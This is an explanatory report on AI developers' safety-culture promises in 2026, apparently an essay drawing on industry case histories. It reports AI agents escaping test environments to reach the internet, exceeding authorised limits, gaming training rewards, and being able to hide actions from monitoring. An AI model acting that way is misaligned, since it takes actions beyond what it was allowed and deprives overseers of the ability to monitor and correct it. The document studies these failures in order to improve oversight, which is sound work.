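OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on catastrophic risks. In that policy, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked on further safeguards.

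OpenAI therefore appears to have kept a promise it made before the failure, which specified a threshold and a consequence. This is some evidence in favour of specific commitments. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, and the Hugging Face attack had put the company under heavy public pressure to be cautious.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. Experience may well justify new rules, but a company that can rewrite its own rules can also loosen them just as they begin to apply.

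### The September incident

On September 20, about a month after the August promises, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked.

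The September incident was a new failure much like July's, with a model in a supposedly closed environment again reaching the internet. In July, OpenAI had restarted tests within two days of a repair, and agents promptly found another way out. This time it stopped testing for longer and looked for other ways out before restarting.

One repeat this soon is weak evidence about whether the August reforms reduced the risk. If such escapes had been happening once a month on average, for example, the chance of at least one in the 33 days after August 18 would be 67 per cent without any reform and 42 per cent with reforms that halved the rate.

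OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried on September 28. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Like Exxon's abandonment of the Blackbeard well, the decision shows that people could stop an expensive project, but it doesn't show how often they failed to stop one when they should have.

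### New failures and old ones newly discovered

Many of the incidents that came to light after August had happened earlier. On October 22 METR and Redwood announced several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

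The largest number comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a date for each incident, this total can't show whether the August promises worked. If most of the incidents happened before August, they reflect badly on OpenAI's earlier conduct but not on its reforms.

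Better monitoring could also make OpenAI's record look worse as its conduct improves. Suppose agents used to exceed their limits ten times a month and staff noticed two. If the reforms cut the number to five and staff now notice four, the recorded total doubles even though the real total has halved. Companies under a legal settlement have the same problem when a new monitor starts finding offences.

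Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If he can prove this, it would be a clear case of decoupling.

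No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to the Associated Press, the spokesperson also listed steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar breaches, which partly supports the reply. But a fault that several companies share may still come from the way each of them is run. BP could have made the same defence after the Macondo blowout, when investigators also found serious faults at its contractors.

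### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), but the Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

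The two sides agree on much of what changed. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July.

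OpenAI's name for the arrangement matters less than whether the people who assess a model's dangers depend on the people who want to finish it, as NASA's safety officers depended on the shuttle programme. The new arrangement may be as independent as the old one if the risk specialists answer to Jain and she can stop a run, but it probably isn't if product team leaders decide the specialists' pay and promotion.

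The Next Web also gives the case for the change. Specialists who work next to the engineers may spot trouble sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten. The August pause came after the reorganisation, so somebody at OpenAI still had the authority to stop work.

However, this was the third time in about two years that OpenAI had broken up or reorganised a group working on severe risks, after Leike's team and the AGI Readiness team. Each change may have had good reasons. But promises tend to depend on the people who made them, as NASA's culture-change contract did, and frequent reorganisation makes those promises harder to keep.

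### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, had signed a letter calling for pacing.

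The researchers and the company give conflicting accounts.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak was told that it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| The rules | Staff were still developing policies for the investigation as it went on, and the three followed the norms of the time | The policies were clear, and the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described |
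| Link to safety concerns | The stated reasons were pretexts | There was none, and OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and reported her mistake within minutes. Financial Express printed OpenAI's statement of October 9 in full. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

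A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and safety researchers have wide access to it as part of their job. But the dismissals could discourage others even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Colleagues who don't know which act crossed the line may avoid outside researchers altogether. The three researchers said former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. The three are not neutral witnesses, and a confidential survey by outsiders would be better evidence.

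OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included embedding outside evaluators and keeping debate open. The letter also asked the company to specify how employees may work with outside safety groups. A written rule would reassure staff more than another statement that OpenAI values debate, because employees could check their own conduct against it.

### "The time for trial and error is over"

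David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, also resigned that autumn after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he objected to OpenAI releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

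Mint quotes his description of a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". The repair of July 5 and 6 fits that description well. Staff fixed what they had found and resumed testing, and the agents got out again. OpenAI's conduct in September fits it less well, because the company looked for further flaws before restarting training. In response to the essay, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had recently done both.

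Robinson worked at OpenAI and helped write its Preparedness Framework. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and those who think the company is careful enough rarely write essays saying so. His account is a reason to look for evidence about how OpenAI makes decisions, such as records of the launches he thought it rushed.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On September 12 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for such work, which included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

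OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Many of the terms appear in Mother Jones and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which employees they may speak to |
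| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

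This arrangement goes considerably further than a declaration, because the assessors can examine unreleased models and some can see training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

The assessors' access is also less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. An OpenAI employee could do both. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

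These limits matter most for learning about culture. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager pressed her to dismiss an alert, and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The Baker panel, by contrast, had final say over its report about BP.

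The four assessors' tasks are also mainly technical. They will test whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch it, and METR may learn how staff respond through its work on monitoring. But none of the four is mainly assigned to find out whether employees can stop a run or whether the 30-minute rule holds when a deadline is near. The first METR and Redwood review had the same gap.

The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give assessors much less access. METR got a contract, so the first fear was wrong. The second was more accurate, although OpenAI might have set the same limits without the dismissals. Thezvi welcomes the programme and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems fair, though OpenAI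 calls this a first phase, and wider access in the next one would bring it closer to keeping the promise.

### Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during tests. Its July 30 disclosure concerned three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic apparently discovered these earlier failures only after OpenAI's experience had shown what to look for.

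In its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. A company can disclose an incident long after it happened, so the order of these announcements doesn't show that the August measures failed.

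Anthropic had weakened an important promise before any of this became public. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

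Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of ignoring it, so this isn't decoupling. But the change does show how little a voluntary promise binds a company under competitive pressure. Anthropic could change its policy by publishing a new version, whereas the Navy has written SUBSAFE's requirements into contracts.

Anthropic had weakened its pledge but still paused some of its work that summer. OpenAI paused under a written rule that it was about to revise. Two companies are far too few to show whether written rules make pauses more likely, especially since both had recently suffered embarrassing breaches and faced questions from politicians.

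Anthropic made the pledge on embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation. Outside evaluators can therefore reveal information that a company might prefer to present in its own way, although this assessment covered the pace of Anthropic's research, not why its models had broken into other organisations.

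### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Its failures mostly concern what Grok says or shows to the public, so outsiders noticed them within hours or days.

| Date | Failure | What xAI said or did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Blamed one employee and removed the instruction |
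| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Blamed an unauthorised change, and promised to publish Grok's instructions, review every change to them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team |
| July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler | Apologised, blamed outdated code and removed it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children when users asked for them | Restricted the feature to paying users, then said that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

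According to xAI, the first two failures both happened because somebody changed Grok's instructions without proper review, so they had a similar organisational cause. xAI fixed the first by removing the instruction and promised a stronger review process only after the second. Most of what it promised in May 2025 was a small compliance programme, with a rule, a review and a team to watch for breaches.

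xAI kept at least part of that promise. It published Grok's instructions, and in July outsiders could read that the company had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Publication helped people work out what might have gone wrong, but it didn't prevent the failure. The monitoring team should have been able to limit the damage, yet xAI said that the faulty code had been active for 16 hours.

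The image scandal happened because xAI chose to offer an image tool with loose limits, and people used it in a way that was easy to foresee. Reviewing changes to Grok's instructions could not have prevented this, because the cause was a product decision, not an unauthorised instruction. To prevent it, xAI would have needed someone with the authority to delay the tool until its limits worked.

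## How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

Most of the evidence on culture-change commitments comes from refineries, spacecraft, hospitals, banks and chemical plants, and specialists disagree about how much of it applies to companies that train AI models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI isn't exceptional. It draws lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, and argues that the same preconditions, including rushed work, suppressed bad news and poor judgement of risk, are widespread in the technology industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI does differ, because its abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, a model might conceal what it can do, and some harms could be irreversible. Developers may therefore be unable to learn from accidents as airlines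 did.

Kroll and colleagues mainly describe organisations, while Stelling and colleagues describe the hazard, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Evidence about how managers behave under pressure should therefore carry over to AI developers better than evidence about which safeguards work.

### Competition to release

Kroll and colleagues observe that when a project runs late, people often make up the time by cutting safety margins. One of their examples is the submarine Scorpion, though they wrongly treat its loss as a failure of SUBSAFE, which had never certified it. For AI, they point to talk of a "race" and to the rapid release of new models. This is evidence that developers are under pressure, but it doesn't show how much that pressure reduces safety.

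NASA's standards slipped without anyone planning it, whereas some AI developers have written down in advance when they might relax theirs. Stelling and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If one company lowers its standards, clauses like these give the others a reason to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

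Companies sometimes remain cautious under competitive pressure, though. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will accept. A service meant to work 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up that allowance, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

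Software companies can keep a rule that delays releases. But an outage hurts the company that causes it, while an agent that escapes from a test mostly hurts someone else, such as Hugging Face. Kroll and colleagues conclude that outsiders have to enforce safety where it conflicts with a company's own interests.

### Warnings that don't reach the right person

Kroll and colleagues recount that risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed the assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed in a run by depositors.

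OpenAI's staff also saw warnings weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the resemblance is partial. Nobody has shown that they suppressed the warnings or altered a test to get a better result. Different people knew different things, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the agents' messages. A rule about who must be told, and how soon, might fix that, but urging staff to be braver wouldn't.

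AI developers have one advantage over refineries, because computers can record almost everything an agent does. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace than many engineered products, but that companies usually record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly, if at all. After an incident, a developer may know every command an agent issued but not why an engineer let the test continue. Accident inquiries have found that information about why people made their decisions matters most.

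### Relying on staff to speak up

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside an AI developer, so they depend heavily on its staff. Kroll and colleagues think a good culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object, but that the objection changes nothing unless managers have agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They also cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the disagreement was only a role. A company would therefore probably gain little by appointing an official sceptic without real power.

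AI researchers have more bargaining power than most refinery workers because companies compete to hire them. A researcher who thinks an employer is careless can move to a competitor, and the threat of losing several researchers may make managers listen. But a researcher who leaves can no longer object to the next decision from inside the company. Scarce skills also don't always protect people in a dispute over confidential information, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows, regardless of who was right in that case.

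Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI dismissed them two days after it signed an accord promising to work with outside auditors. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and isn't a neutral observer. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

### A hazard that changes with each model

SUBSAFE and the hospital catheter projects each dealt with a hazard that stayed much the same. Seawater threatens a submarine in the same way it did in 1963. An AI developer, by contrast, can fix every known flaw in a test environment and then train a model skilled enough to find another. Old safeguards can also become less effective. Koch reports that OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor.

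Developers also say little about how they would identify new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' policies on this, and none scored more than 10 per cent.

This makes it harder to apply one of the most useful findings from controlled trials, that programmes tended to work best against a particular hazard whose causes researchers understood. A developer can still define a hazard by its outcome, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, so that the definition applies even when the method is new. SUBSAFE similarly covers water entering through any pipe. Defining a hazard this way would help xAI less, because its failures ranged from altered instructions to sexualised images.

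Organisational causes may also persist after a model is replaced, as they did at NASA after the faulty O-rings were replaced. For example, a rule that staff must search for further flaws before restarting a test would have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026 and would be just as useful for the next model.

### More failures to count

If a major accident happened once every ten years, it would take about 46 years without one to get strong evidence that a reform had halved the risk. If AI agents escaped once a month, it would take less than five months without an escape.

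A yearly count of escapes would help show whether a reform was working, even if some escapes continued. Suppose a developer would average 12 escapes a year without a reform and six with one that works. The chance of recording eight or fewer in a year is about 85 per cent if the reform works and about 16 per cent if it does nothing. Outsiders could therefore judge some AI promises much sooner than they could judge BP's.

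A yearly count of escapes is useful only if people know how much work the agents did. If a developer tripled its use of agents and halved the rate of escapes, a yearly total of 12 would rise to 18 even though the agents had become safer. A better measure would be escapes per million hours of agent activity.

The count also depends on how many escapes staff notice, which an auditor could check by staging some. Kroll and colleagues describe chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a working system to see how it copes. If an auditor staged 50 escapes and staff caught 40, that would suggest staff also miss about a fifth of the real ones. Real escapes may be harder to spot, especially if a model tries to hide them, so the true share could be higher.

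A more serious objection is that frequent, minor escapes may have different causes from those of a catastrophe. BP reduced everyday injuries without making an explosion less likely. An AI developer could likewise stop its agents from accessing the internet without permission and still fail to notice a model that was dangerous in another way.

### What a staff campaign can't reach

Zohar's trials worked by changing what supervisors said to their crews, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on its training, instructions and tools, not on a supervisor's example. A staff campaign could not directly fix the training rewards that encouraged OpenAI's agents to get answers in unintended ways.

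People still choose those rewards, grant agents access to tools and decide whether to restart a failed test, and the older evidence applies to these decisions. If a team's bonuses depend on finishing a model quickly, Hopkins's argument about pay is as relevant to an AI developer as to an oil company.

The finding that engineering changes work better than persuasion also applies to AI developers, but less strongly, because OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in the barriers that confined them, which a hazard like a saw blade doesn't do. Cutting off the agents' internet access is still likely to do more good than a training course for staff, but the developer has to keep testing the barrier as its models improve.

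Kroll and colleagues cite long-standing research showing that people who only watch an automated system become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide, although the system was also supposed to detect the woman. An engineer who watches thousands of agents could end up in a similar position. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

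### No long-standing inspectorate

Peer inspection at nuclear plants and self-policing at factories both depended partly on active regulators. AI developers in the United States have no comparable regulator. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for reviewing advanced models before their release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Programmes that worked in inspected industries will therefore probably achieve less at AI developers.

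AI developers do face some outside pressure, however. California has sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Lawsuits and investigations can make carelessness expensive, but they usually begin after something has gone wrong.

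An inspectorate wouldn't guarantee safety either. Japan's regulators had come to serve the nuclear industry before Fukushima, and American inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse. A new AI inspectorate would also need experts who understood the models, and developers could pay many of them much more.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union has written culture directly into its guidance for AI developers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to manage large-scale risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. In the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories undertake to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter gives examples of what would indicate one:

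- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can question and challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys ask whether staff feel able to raise concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
- The company reminds staff each year of its whistleblower policy.
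- The company doesn't retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

The list of indicators is much better than a bare promise to value safety, because independence and incentives are structural and an auditor can check what happened to each report. The survey is weaker evidence. The indicators are only examples, with no minimum score, so a company could emphasise the ones it finds easiest to meet.

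California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to write vague ones, because a statement that a company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate.

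SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't clearly cover a researcher who talks to an independent group such as METR, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. The EU code's indicator on retaliation has a similar gap because it concerns reports to the authorities.

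### Scoring what companies have written

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the non-profit group SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for a framework that didn't mention the subject to 100 per cent for one that dealt with it in an exemplary way. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

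Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the weakness isn't due to a lack of known methods.

Three of the criteria concern culture. These are some of the scores:

| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
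|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon, 50% | Meta and Google DeepMind, 10% |
| Attention to risk in daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Eight companies, 10% or less |
| Freedom to speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | OpenAI, 25% |

NVIDIA did well on daily work because it promised to run safety drills and interview engineers about early signs of trouble. Anthropic did well on speaking up because it promised to let staff report anonymously, protect them from retaliation and not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework contained no promise not to retaliate.

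The scores measure what a company has written, not how its people behave. xAI scored at least 50 per cent on all three cultural criteria, and its credit for leadership rested partly on a statement that it "seriously considers safety and security". A few months after publishing its framework, it released an image tool that users exploited to make sexualised pictures of real people. The framework mainly covers catastrophic risks, so the release doesn't directly contradict it, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of culture. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the gap between documents and practice, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report it had promised.

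SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that SaferAI then scored. Anthropic's scores predate the version of its policy that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Even so, publishing a score for each promise makes it easier to see when a company quietly removes a promise. For example, xAI's first framework committed it to letting outsiders test its safeguards, but the next version didn't.

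### Audits that would examine culture

Checking behaviour would require access to the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine a developer as a whole, including its safety culture, decision-making and response to incidents. They found that outside assessors mostly test models and seldom look at culture. The proposed auditors would read internal records and interview staff, who might reveal that a team habitually cuts corners.

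They warn that an auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one product and still be wrong about the company. A public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while a research model at the same company has few. An audit of only the chatbot could miss problems like the Hugging Face attack, which mainly involved a research prototype.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is current best practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as culture in depth, with extra reviews after serious incidents.

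The proposal includes rules to protect auditors' independence, such as disclosing financial ties and preventing companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which is sensible in light of the trial with factory auditors in Gujarat. But the benefits of AI audits are still hypothetical, and some contributors to the proposal work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would probably carry out such audits.

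### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts, the companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results and enforce repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

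The accord has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

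These structural changes have deadlines, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have made them. But an auditor hired on time may still lack independence or sufficient access. None of the four layers specifies who can stop a training run, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with similar weaknesses.

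### Turning a vague promise into a testable one

"We will change our culture" can't be tested, because it doesn't say what will change or by when. An AI developer could replace it with a promise like this one, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| Part of the promise | Example | Support from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | From a stated date, the safety lead on duty can halt any training run or test. Only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing | Good case histories, but no trials |
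| Deadline | The rule covers every team by March 1, 2027 | Little direct evidence |
| Public measure | Each quarter, the company publishes escapes per million hours of agent activity, and the share of genuine alerts that led to a pause within an hour | Good for measuring, weak for publishing |
| Outside checker | An auditor paid from a shared fund samples the alerts and stages test escapes | A randomised trial supports independent payment; staged escapes are conjecture |
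| Consequence | If fewer than 95 per cent of those pauses happen on time, the company starts no larger training run until the auditor confirms a repair | Some cases where regulators imposed it; conjecture where the company imposes it on itself |

The authority to stop work has the most consistent support in the case histories, especially in the contrast between SUBSAFE and NASA. Site reliability engineering provides a precedent in the software industry. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework lets executives make decisions without the company's safety advisory group. If executives had to give a written reason for overruling the safety lead, an auditor could count how often they did so and check whether they had good grounds.

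A deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, but BP's failure to correct hazards at Texas City suggests that it does little else. The deadline needs to be early enough that the executives who made the promise are still at the company to answer for it.

Regular measurement has better support, from Zohar's trials and the hospital catheter projects. But the figures in both were mainly for people inside the organisation. Publishing an AI developer's figures would help outsiders, but it would also give managers a reason to classify real alerts as false alarms. The consequence in the example therefore depends on late pauses rather than the number of escapes, so that a team isn't punished for finding one. The auditor would still have to check the alerts that staff dismissed.

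The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. What they check matters too. The auditors who certified chemical companies examined management systems, and their work had no detectable effect on accidents or emissions. An AI auditor who confirmed only that a stop rule existed might do no better, so the example has the auditor test whether staff use it.

The consequence is the hardest part to arrange. Wells Fargo couldn't grow, and TEPCO couldn't restart its largest plant, until a regulator was satisfied. A company that imposes a similar limit on itself can also remove it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. An AI developer could follow the Navy's example and write the limit into a contract, perhaps with a large customer or an insurer. It is unknown whether either would enforce the limit if that meant waiting longer for the next model.
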